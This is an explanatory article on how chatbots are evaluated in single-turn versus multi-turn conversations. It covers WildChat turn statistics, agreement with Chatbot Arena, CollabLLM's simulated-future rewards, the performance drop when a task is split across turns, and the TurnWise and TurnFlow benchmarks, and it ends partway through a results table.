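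The formulas work equally well with other labels. For advice on fixing a router, the label could record whether a rater liked the instructions or whether the user's connection worked afterwards. These are different quantities, so the developer has to choose between them before collecting labels.

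## What are the arguments for and against testing chat one turn at a time?

Most chatbot tests stop after the first reply, although a user following a chatbot's advice on fixing a router may need several exchanges before the connection works. Developers have good reasons for testing this way.

### The case for single-turn tests

Single-turn tests take little work to run because each prompt needs only one reply and one or two judgments. A live five-turn conversation needs five replies and four more user messages before the full conversation can be scored, and the model has to process the conversation so far each time it replies.

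A single-turn test gives every model the same input, while in a live conversation only the opening message is the same. If one model answers a tax question with a table and another asks which country the user lives in, the user's next messages will differ, and the two models will then be doing different tasks. A gap between their final scores may come from the models or from the paths the conversations took, so developers need more conversations than single-turn prompts to detect the same difference in quality.

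*MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing programs that choose which model should answer each message, uses both recorded and live conversations. For the static test, nine models answered every user message in 3,996 recorded conversations, given the original conversation up to that point, and a judge rated the answers. To score a new program, the platform only has to look up the ratings for the answers from the models the program picks. For the live test, a simulated user has to hold new conversations with each program, because a reply can change what the user asks next.

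Mistakes are easier to trace in a single reply. When a conversation about a household budget ends with the wrong total, the model may have misread the first message, lost a figure from the third or added incorrectly in the fifth. Graf and colleagues point out that a low score on many conversational benchmarks could reflect trouble handling conversation or just trouble with the task.

Finally, a single-turn test can use a real person's message exactly as written. Live tests usually rely on a language model to simulate the user. According to *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an article on two projects that use simulated users, real people wrote shorter and more fragmented messages, showed more emotion and often changed direction unexpectedly. A model that does well with a simulated user could therefore do badly with real people.

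These advantages matter little unless single-turn tests pick the right models. The tests can do this because a model that writes better first replies will often write better later ones too. Graf and colleagues found that ten models ranked in nearly the same order on single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same requests.

### How many conversations end after one turn?

Single-turn tests are also realistic to the extent that real conversations are short. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations for *WildChat* between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. About 59% of the conversations ended after one turn, and only 3.7% went beyond ten.

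A single-turn test covers most WildChat conversations from start to finish but leaves out most of the replies that people read. The average conversation had 2.52 turns, so the 59% of conversations with one turn contain only 23% of all turns (0.59 / 2.52). The other 77% belong to conversations that average 4.7 turns. First replies, including those in longer conversations, make up about 40% of all turns.

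Other collections contain longer conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) examined 87,957 conversations that users had chosen to share, and only 27.7% ended after one exchange. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbot services, with an average of 4.62 turns and a median of 2, compared with a median of 1 in WildChat. None of these collections is a random sample of chatbot use. People probably share conversations that are longer or more interesting than usual, so the shared collections may overstate the length of ordinary conversations. WildChat may understate it, since anyone could try the free service without an account and leave after one question.

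Conversation length is also a weak sign of satisfaction, because a user who leaves after one reply may have found the answer or given up. Longer conversations contain more evidence, because users often react to the replies they get. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found user feedback on a reply in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection, feedback came in turn 3.1 on average, after a single-turn test would have ended.

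### What agreement with Chatbot Arena showed

In 2024, the strongest evidence for single-turn benchmarks was that they ranked models much as visitors to Chatbot Arena did. The usual measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Dubois and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval across 38 models. Li and colleagues reported 0.93 for Arena-Hard across 20 models, and 0.99 against the Arena's ranking on hard English prompts when both rankings controlled for style.

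Arena-Hard was also good at telling models apart. The confidence intervals of the two scores did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 85.8% on Chatbot Arena, even though Arena-Hard used 500 prompts and Chatbot Arena had more than 10,000 votes per model. Arena-Hard is therefore well suited to developers who need a quick, cheap check on a new version.

A high rank correlation can still hide disagreement where it matters most. For *n* models without ties it is

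$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d_i* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. If two rankings of 20 models are identical except that the top four are in reverse order, the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the correlation is still 0.985. A developer choosing among those four would get exactly the wrong advice. The correlations were also lower in *Auto-Arena* (2024), which compared rankings of only nine models. They were 0.82 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.86 for Arena-Hard.

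Li and colleagues used their filter to select 250 prompts from WildChat, and the resulting benchmark had a correlation of 0.92 with the Arena. A benchmark of 250 random WildChat prompts reached only 0.46. The filter drops vague requests and gives low marks to topics such as flirting by text message, so the higher correlation applies only to the kind of request that passes the filter. Li and colleagues also list the lack of multi-turn conversations as a limitation.

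A more basic problem is that Arena votes also mostly concern first replies. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.3 turns per vote. The website let users continue if they couldn't choose after the first turn, but most didn't need to. In a later set of 1.26 million votes, studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), 86% came from single-turn conversations. In Search Arena, a version for models that search the web, 73% of the 7,000 comparisons in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) were single-turn. Agreement with such votes shows that a judge can predict which first reply people prefer, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge can predict which model they would prefer after working with it for half an hour.

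*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,113 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website. Users cast 88.7% of these votes after one turn, and among them, a reply had 30.1% higher odds of winning if it used one standard deviation more bold text than its rival. After two or more turns, the odds were only 7.4% higher. Formatting may impress people less once they have tried to use the answers, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In 11.2% of conversations, people continued after voting, so their votes could not reflect what came later.

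Rankings also don't show whether any of the replies were good enough. Chen and colleagues followed votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of voters who called both replies bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which the researchers attribute to voters' rising standards. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair still won about two thirds of the votes that had a winner. A benchmark could have matched the Arena's ranking perfectly throughout without showing that people were becoming less satisfied with the same models.

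### Valuing a reply by what it leads to

The main objection to single-turn scoring would remain even if the judge agreed perfectly with people who read one reply. A single-turn score values a reply by how it reads now, whereas its value in use includes what it leads to. The two quantities can be written as

$$S(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[J(h,m)\right]$$

$$V(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f\,\mid\,h,m)}\left[R(h,m,f)\right]$$

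Here *h* is the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, and *m* is the reply. *J* is the judge's score for the reply, and *S* is the average of *J* over repeated scorings. The variable *f* is the rest of the conversation, which depends on the reply, and *R* is the value of the whole conversation to the user. *V* is the average of *R* over the ways the conversation might continue.

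If the conversation always ended with the reply, an accurate judge could rank replies by how much they help the user. The judge's ranking differs from a ranking by actual helpfulness when much of a reply's benefit or harm comes later. For example, a request to try one step and report back may seem to offer little but save the user an hour, and a polished answer may send the user in the wrong direction.

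*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* argues that the same problem affects training. People who rate single replies never see what a clarifying question would have led to, so they tend to reward an immediate answer. Models trained on their ratings then too readily answer before establishing what the user needs.

Suppose a user asks how to delete a page from a file. The file is a word-processor document with probability 0.6 and a PDF with probability 0.4. One model immediately gives instructions for a word processor. If the file is a PDF, the user explains this, and the model's second reply solves the problem with probability 0.7. Another model first asks what kind of file it is, and its second reply solves the problem with probability 0.95.

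| Strategy | Chance of success | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Ask first | 0.95 | 2 |

Let *c* be the cost of one turn to the user, as a fraction of the value of success. Asking first is better if

$$0.95 - 2c > 0.88 - 1.4c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < \frac{0.07}{0.6} \approx 0.12$$

A user should prefer the immediate answer if they would give up more than 12 percentage points of success to avoid one more exchange, and the question otherwise.

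A judge that assumes the likelier reading of the request will probably choose complete, correct instructions over a clarifying question. A judge that considers both readings but scores only the current reply will still prefer the instructions, because they have a 0.6 chance of solving the problem and the question hasn't solved anything yet. This is true no matter how little the user minds another turn.

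The effect on a benchmark could be large. Suppose 20% of its prompts are ambiguous like this one, and two models are equally good on the rest. The model that responds with a clarifying question loses on every ambiguous prompt, so its win rate is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. But its users would succeed 1.4 percentage points more often overall if the extra turns were no burden to them.

The result in this example depends heavily on how often the model recovers from a wrong guess. If it recovered with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7, asking would be better for any *c* below about 0.32. At 0.875 or higher, asking would have no advantage even if *c* were zero. Recovery may be hard, since Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that models did worse when users revealed a task over several turns. Asking also makes little sense when one reading is much more likely. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, answering at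 once succeeds 97% of the time.

The model often has a third option, which is to give brief instructions for both kinds of file. This could well be the best reply here, and a single-turn judge can recognize it as complete. It works less well when the request could mean many things or each answer would be long, such as when a user asks for a cover letter without mentioning the job or the applicant.

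Real requests are often underspecified, meaning they omit details needed to answer them correctly. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much such omissions lower models' scores. They took 653 questions about pictures from Korean online forums, such as how to remove the part left in the ceiling after taking down a hook. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to include the missing details, and people checked the rewrites. The six models tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on the rewritten questions, with GPT-5 going from 48.0% to 57.6% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%.

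Some of that gain probably came from the rewritten questions doing part of the task, since they described what the pictures showed and sometimes named things the user hadn't, such as the video game in a screenshot. The models also had only one turn, so the experiment doesn't show how much they could have recovered by asking the user for clarification. It shows that tests built from clear, complete prompts can make models look more useful than they are with questions as people write them.

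### CollabLLM: training on simulated futures

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to train a model on the value of what its replies lead to. For each candidate reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns, and they do this several times. The reply's reward is the average value of the conversations that result:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f\,\mid\,h,m)}\left[R^*(h,m,f \mid g)\right]$$

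This "multiturn-aware reward" is the quantity *V* from above, with *g* for the user's goal. The simulated user knows the goal, but the model has to find it out. For a complete conversation *t*, Wu and colleagues approximate the value as

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx Q(t, y_g) - \min\left[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\,1\right] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

The first term compares the final product of the conversation with a reference solution *y_g*, for instance by checking whether a program passes its tests. The second penalizes length by λ per token, up to a maximum of 1. For code and math, λ was 0.0005, so the penalty reached its maximum at 2,000 tokens. The last term is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

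GPT-4o-mini played the user in the simulation, which looked two turns ahead and sampled three continuations for each reply. Wu and colleagues used the rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in several ways. The most successful version used online DPO, in which the model generates replies during training and becomes more likely to produce those with higher rewards.

They tested it with simulated users on writing documents, coding and math, and compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt to ask clarifying questions. BLEU, in the first row, measures word overlap with the article the simulated user had in mind.

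| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents, interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code, interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Math, interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues summarize this as a relative improvement over the prompted model of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. On the 200 math problems, the number of correct answers rose from 25 to 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CollabLLM's conversations were also about 13% shorter on average than the prompted model's.

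The interactivity scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the judge's rubric gives the highest mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and the training reward included a similar rating. The simulated user was also told to be vague at first, which favors a model that asks questions.

A more useful comparison kept the task the same and varied the reward. On documents, a model trained with a judge's helpfulness score for the immediate reply did worse on word overlap, length and interactivity than models trained with rewards based on simulated future turns. Looking further ahead generally helped but took more computation, and Wu and colleagues settled on two turns.

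They also give an example of a judge making the same mistake as in the file-deletion case. A user asked for a function to split a text file into words with NLTK, a programming library. One reply contained complete code, which also converted the text to lowercase and removed common words, though the user had asked for neither. The other reply first asked about the user's preferences. A judge scored the complete code higher for immediate helpfulness. In the simulated continuations, the user objected to the code's extra steps and the final program still failed, while the conversation that began with questions produced a program that passed. The reward based on these simulations was much higher for asking.

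### The trial with 201 people

Success with simulated users might not carry over to real people, so Wu and colleagues recruited 201 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, assigned at random, without being told which one. Participants first made notes about their topic, then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. They rated the interaction after every three exchanges and the document at the end.

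User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. Among CollabLLM users, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. The gap was smaller for ratings of at least 8 (91.4% compared with 88.5%), so the benefit was mostly in turning good ratings into very good ones. Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the other two assistants rose as the conversation went on. A test of only the first reply could not have detected this difference.

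The trial is good evidence that a model can learn to be a better writing partner, but its design favored assistants that ask questions. The instructions told participants to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. Everyone also had to complete eight exchanges, so a question delayed them less than it would delay someone who wanted a quick answer. Participants rated their own documents, and enjoying the process may have made them more generous. *CollabLLM*, a research summary from Microsoft, where several of the paper's authors work, reports that the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

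### Do users want to answer questions?

Defenders of single-turn judging can reply that judges are often right to mark down clarifying questions, because users often dislike them. People come to a chatbot for an answer, and a question makes them type more and wait longer.

The trial supports this up to a point. People spent the most time with the model that was only prompted to ask questions, and 15.6% less with CollabLLM. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over", and CollabLLM drew a similar complaint about having to repeat information. But others liked CollabLLM's questions because they raised things the writer hadn't considered. The complaints were about repetition, which a judge can detect only if it is given the earlier turns.

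A user can also leave. In the file-deletion example, suppose a fraction *a* of users close the window when the model asks its question. The chance of success after asking falls to 0.95 × (1 − *a*), which drops below 0.88 once *a* exceeds about 7%. Asking is then the worse strategy even if the remaining users don't mind the extra turn. This assumes the 0.7 chance of recovery already accounts for people who leave after a wrong answer. A study that requires paid participants to complete eight exchanges can't measure how many ordinary users would leave.

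A model that learns to ask clarifying questions may ask them too often. Wu and colleagues tested this with questions about short stories, some ambiguous and some clear. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model and 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90.4% for the original model and 95.6% for GPT-4o. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when a request is ambiguous, CollabLLM does better than the original model only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous.

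The story test needed only one turn because people had already labeled each question as ambiguous or clear. Developers could add such labels to an ordinary benchmark and give models credit for asking a clarifying question when one is appropriate. This would remove the automatic penalty in the file-deletion example with little extra work. Developers would still need at least one more turn to find out whether the model had asked the right question and could use the answer.

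## Do models do worse when a task is spread over several turns?

A clarifying question helps only if the model can combine the answer with what the user said earlier. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once in pieces over several turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* and found that performance fell by 39% on average when the task arrived in pieces. They first released their results in 2025, so the models date from that year or earlier.

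### How the test splits a task

The test uses 90 to 120 instructions from existing benchmarks for each of six tasks. The model has to write a Python function, write a database query, write calls to software tools ("actions"), solve a grade-school math problem, caption a table, or summarize about twenty documents.

Laban and colleagues use a language model to divide each instruction into pieces of information, which they call shards, and to rewrite each piece as a message that a user might type. The first piece gives the overall goal, and each of the others adds one detail. To check that nothing is missing, they run the original instruction, the pieces merged into one message, and the merged pieces in shuffled order, ten times each. They keep an instruction only if both merged versions get at least 80% of the original's score, and then review the pieces by hand.

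In one math problem, Jay wants to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user mentions his sister, his rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting.

Suppose the user mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then will probably divide 60 by 20 and get 3 hours. After the melting comes up, the model can start over and get 5 hours. But it may instead adjust its earlier answer, calculating that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

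GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the whole instruction and reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing one that fits the conversation. For example, if the tested model asks about melting, the simulated user can reveal that detail. The tested model gets no warning that the request is incomplete. Whenever a reply contains an answer, the software extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out, and the best answer counts. This scoring favors the multi-turn setting, because a model with the full instruction gets only one attempt. In a hand check, simulator errors affected about 2% of conversations.

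### How much performance fell

Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times per model in each of three settings, producing more than 200,000 conversations at a cost of about $5,000. In the control setting, models received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list and kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss. The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

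| Task | Full instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn | Loss from full to one per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 25% |
| Database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 51% |
| Actions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 34% |
| Table caption | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 23% |
| Summary | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

The overall figure of 39% is the average of such percentage losses across tasks and models. GPT-4.1's six losses average 38%. Every model did worse on every task. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason step by step before each reply, still lost 36% and 39%.

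### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model never solves certain problems or that it solves them only some of the time. To separate these possibilities, Laban and colleagues compute three numbers from the scores *S*₁ to *S_N* of repeated runs on one instruction:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

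*P* is average performance. *A* is aptitude, the score a model reaches in its best runs. *U* is unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs. The researchers then average each number over all instructions.

When models received the task over several turns, their aptitude fell from about 76 to 65, a loss of roughly 15%. Their unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly keep their ability but become much less consistent.

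The split between aptitude and unreliability is less informative than it seems because four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when given the full instruction, but in only six of ten when the instruction is split over several turns. Average performance falls from 100 to 60, aptitude stays at 100, and unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Any number of successes from two to eight would give the same aptitude and unreliability. A problem that only became harder could therefore look like one on which the model became erratic.

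Models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time. Laban and colleagues recommend that users whose conversation has gone wrong start a new one with all the details in one message. Reducing randomness helps less. At a temperature of 0, multi-turn unreliability was still about 30 points, because small differences in early turns grow as the conversation continues.

Revealing one detail at a time may seem artificial, so Laban and colleagues also split 31 longer instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even with only two pieces. The researchers conclude that the number of pieces matters little, but GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 49 points with two pieces to 71 with eight.

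### Have newer models closed the gap?

Models from 2026 still do worse when a task is spread over several turns. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in September 2026 on the same six kinds of task. Scores fell by an average of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 points for Grok 4.5. GPT-4o, which is two years older than Luna, lost 19.3 points in the same test, so Luna's loss was about 29% smaller. Grok scored highest when given the full instruction at once, but its scores fell more than Luna's.

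These losses are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Li and colleagues scored the final answer instead of the best attempt, set the temperature to 0 and limited each reply to 1,000 tokens.

The size of the loss also depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions that require several facts to answer. The user revealed one clue per turn, and the score measured how many words the answer shared with the correct one. Scores fell by 17% without access to documents, by 11.7% when the software searched a document collection using everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it searched using only the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47%, less than half the increase in the original study. A wrong early guess may do less damage on these questions because the model can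 replace a name or date more easily than it can repair a program.

Handa and Azad also used the merged pieces as a control. With some search methods, much of the loss already appeared in this control, because the rewording changed which documents the search found. A developer who compared only the full question with the multi-turn version would have wrongly attributed this search failure to the conversation.

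### Why models lose their way

Laban and colleagues propose four causes:

- Models answer too early. In code and math conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.
- Models build on their earlier wrong answers. Their final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction, as if they had kept adding to a draft that needed replacing.
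- Models give too much weight to the first and last turns and neglect details from the middle.
- Models write long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. Later, a model may confuse these assumptions with what the user actually asked for.

The evidence about early answers is correlational, and differences between problems may explain part of the correlation. Problems that prompt a model to wait before answering may also be easier to solve once all the details are available.

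Li and colleagues tested the second cause more directly. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering about a seventh of the average loss across the five models, which suggests that the models' earlier replies were not the whole problem.

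The average effect was small, but effects on individual tasks were large and went in both directions. Scores rose by 22.3 points on actions and fell by 13.3 on code, where earlier drafts of a program probably contain useful work. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 51% of failed conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures.

Some of those improvements would have happened anyway if the model had tried again. To check this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and regenerated its final reply, both with its original earlier replies and with neutral ones in their place. The final replies scored 36 points higher with the neutral ones. A model's earlier replies can clearly make its later ones worse, but deleting them all is a poor general remedy.

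Other simple remedies helped only partly. When the simulated user repeated all earlier details in every message, results improved by 15% to 20% but stayed below those for the full instruction. Warning the model that the request might be incomplete raised performance by only about 1%.

### Is the user's silence to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. When a request is vague, a provisional answer based on what most users would want is often reasonable, and training for helpfulness encourages it. This causes problems when the answer rests on a wrong assumption and the user doesn't object. The simulated user usually just adds the next detail, and the model may take this as approval of its answer so far.

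Liu and colleagues express this by dividing the model's job into two parts:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{conversation}) = \sum_{\text{intent}} P(\text{reply} \mid \text{intent}) \cdot P(\text{intent} \mid \text{conversation})$$

The first factor is how well the model carries out a request once it has identified what the user wants. The second is how well it identifies this from the conversation. In their view, spreading a task over several turns worsens only the second.

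To test this, they placed another model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant to rewrite the conversation as one complete request. The mediator's instructions come from comparing a few failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks. The table shows GPT-5.2's scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| Task | Full instruction | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, with mediator |
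|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 83.2 | 39.4 | 69.1 |
| Database | 96.3 | 49.4 | 64.5 |
| Actions | 90.2 | 35.6 | 76.2 |
| Math | 94.5 | 69.6 | 80.6 |

The mediator recovered a little over half of the average loss and did much better than memory aids. GPT-4o-mini averaged 53.6 without help, 54.7 with a summary of the conversation, 56.5 with a system that stores facts about the user, and 73.9 with the mediator. Models therefore need more than a reminder of the facts. Liu and colleagues also presented the pieces in a logical order, so the loss can't be due to a confusing order.

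But the mediator's success doesn't show which explanation is right. One of its rules is to collect the details the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies. That should help whether the model has misread the user's silence or is being misled by its own earlier mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent. This is true in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has revealed all of it. In the original study's control, models that received the same information all at once kept 95.1% of their performance, which shows that it is enough.

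The argument about the simulated user's silence is stronger, because real users often react to the replies they get, as the WildChat conversations showed. A real user who sees a wrong answer may correct it, which the simulated user rarely does. But real users also misremember details, change their minds and give up. For reasons like these, Laban and colleagues think their test probably understates the problem.

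### What training can recover

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) teaches a model from its own behavior in the easier, single-turn setting. The first stage trains it on example conversations in which it asks for missing details or waits, and answers only when it has all the information. Training on examples alone makes models wait too often, so a second stage teaches them to use the information once it is complete.

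In this second stage, one copy of the model, the teacher, receives all the pieces in one message. Another copy, the student, receives them over several turns and writes its own earlier replies. Training then reduces the difference between their predictions for the final answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t \in Y} D_{JS}\left(p_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{student}}\right)$$

*Y* is the set of token positions in the answer, and *p_t* is a copy's probability for each possible next token at position *t*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, *D_JS*, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. Both copies have the same information by this point, so the student learns to answer as it would have if the user had said everything at once.

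Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on math problems spread over several turns from 44.7% to 71.7%. The untrained model reached 71.5% when it received all the pieces of a problem at once, so training closed the gap. The first stage of training alone raised accuracy to only 55.6%. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, training recovered between 75% and 100% of the performance lost in the multi-turn setting. Conversations with three of the larger models also became 26% to 33% shorter, because the models stopped writing long answers based on guesses.

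These results suggest that better training could close the gap. Single-turn accuracy stayed about the same for the four larger models, but the smallest model lost 7.6 points when it received all the pieces at once. With a little extra training, the models also improved on database queries and actions.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. In some practice conversations the user eventually reveals every piece of the problem, and the model earns a reward for answering correctly. In others the user withholds some pieces, and the model earns it for declining to answer. Training starts with complete problems in a single message and moves to problems split into two pieces, then more, as the model improves. Performance on the benchmark rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate at which the model correctly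 declined to answer rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

Both methods train models on the kind of conversation that the test uses, in which a patient user supplies one detail after another. Waiting is a good strategy in these conversations because it has no penalty. People who want a quick provisional answer may find the trained models less helpful, and neither benchmark score would show this.

### When every message is complete

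In many multi-turn conversations, every request makes sense by itself. A user may ask how to grow tomatoes, then which varieties suit a cool climate, then how to store the harvest. Graf and colleagues designed TurnWise to test whether earlier turns still affect the reply to such a request.

Each TurnWise conversation contains up to eight related but self-contained requests, the last of which comes from AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the replies to the earlier ones. A judge compares the tested model's reply to the last request with a single-turn reply to the same request, written either by GPT-4 Turbo, much as in AlpacaEval, or by the tested model itself. In the comparison with the model's own single-turn reply, a score below 50% means that the judge usually prefers the reply the model gave without the earlier conversation.

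| Model | AlpacaEval, single turn | Same requests after earlier turns | Win rate against own single-turn replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

The first two columns rank the ten tested models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98 and only two swaps between neighbors. But every model except Qwen 3 8B lost to its own single-turn replies more often than it won.

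Both results can be true because the models differ from each other far more than each one changes during a conversation. Under Arena-Hard's Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in strength into a win rate, GPT-5 Chat's single-turn win rate of 88.5% puts its replies 2.04 above the baseline's. Its replies after earlier turns win 40.2% of the time against its own single-turn replies, which makes them 0.40 weaker. Their predicted win rate against the baseline is therefore logistic(2.04 − 0.40), or about 84%, close to the measured 83.5%.

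On the same scale, GPT-5 Chat's single-turn replies score about 3.7 higher than Llama 3.1 8B's. If every model loses around 0.4, the order hardly changes. A ranking can help a developer choose the best of these models, but it can't show that the chosen model's later replies are worse than its first ones.

The calculation fits other models less well. It predicts that Olmo 3.1 32B would win 44% of comparisons with the baseline after earlier turns, but the measured rate is 52.4%. Length may explain part of the difference, because the comparison with the baseline corrects for length and the comparison with the model's own replies does not. If a model gives shorter replies late in a conversation because it has already covered the background, a judge biased toward long replies will score them lower. The 40.2% may therefore overstate how much worse GPT-5 Chat's later replies are for a user who has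 read the earlier ones.

TurnWise and the Lost in Conversation test measure different things. In TurnWise, the last message contains everything the model needs, and the earlier replies are fixed and come from a capable model. Comparing the model's replies with its own single-turn replies therefore isolates the effect of the added conversation history. In Lost in Conversation, the model has to assemble the task from several messages and cope with its own earlier mistakes. A model can handle the first situation well and the second badly. GPT-5.2 nearly matched its own single-turn replies in TurnWise but lost more than half of its code score in Liu and colleagues' version of Lost in Conversation.

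Training can reduce this milder loss too. When Graf and colleagues trained an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 additional multi-turn conversations, its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. But its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. Another form of training, which teaches the model to prefer the better of two replies, produced a somewhat smaller gain without lowering the MMLU score.

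### When the task changes along the way

Users also revise their plans as they talk. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 490 scenarios in which a simulated user adds or changes requirements in response to the model's replies. Conversations average about nine turns. A language model then checks the final reply for specific evidence, such as mention of a budget limit, and fixed rules decide whether the reply passes.

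The scenarios cover five kinds of difficulty. In one, called scope creep, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees plans a partnership with a coffee shop. Over several turns the owner adds daily deliveries at 6 a.m., a staffed counter, catering, an online store and subscription boxes, then asks for a schedule. To pass, a reply must point out that the bakery can't do all this. In another, called goal shift, the user asks for help carrying out a plan that later information has made unsound, and the model should revisit the original decision.

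Nine models passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of the scenarios, and Kimi-K3 passed the most. GPT-5.5 passed 96% of the scenarios that required keeping track of several constraints but only 12% of those in which the goal shifted.

To find out whether the conversation caused the failures, the researchers took 320 cases in which a model had consistently failed and merged all the user's information into one prompt. Half of these cases became consistent passes. The researchers also merged cases in which a model had consistently passed, to check that the new format didn't itself make the tasks harder.

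| Difficulty | Average pass rate of nine models | Failures that passed after merging | Passes that still passed after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of several constraints | 92.0% | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Constraints that conflict | 57.4% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| A rule that overrides a preference | 57.2% | 54.7% | 73.0% |
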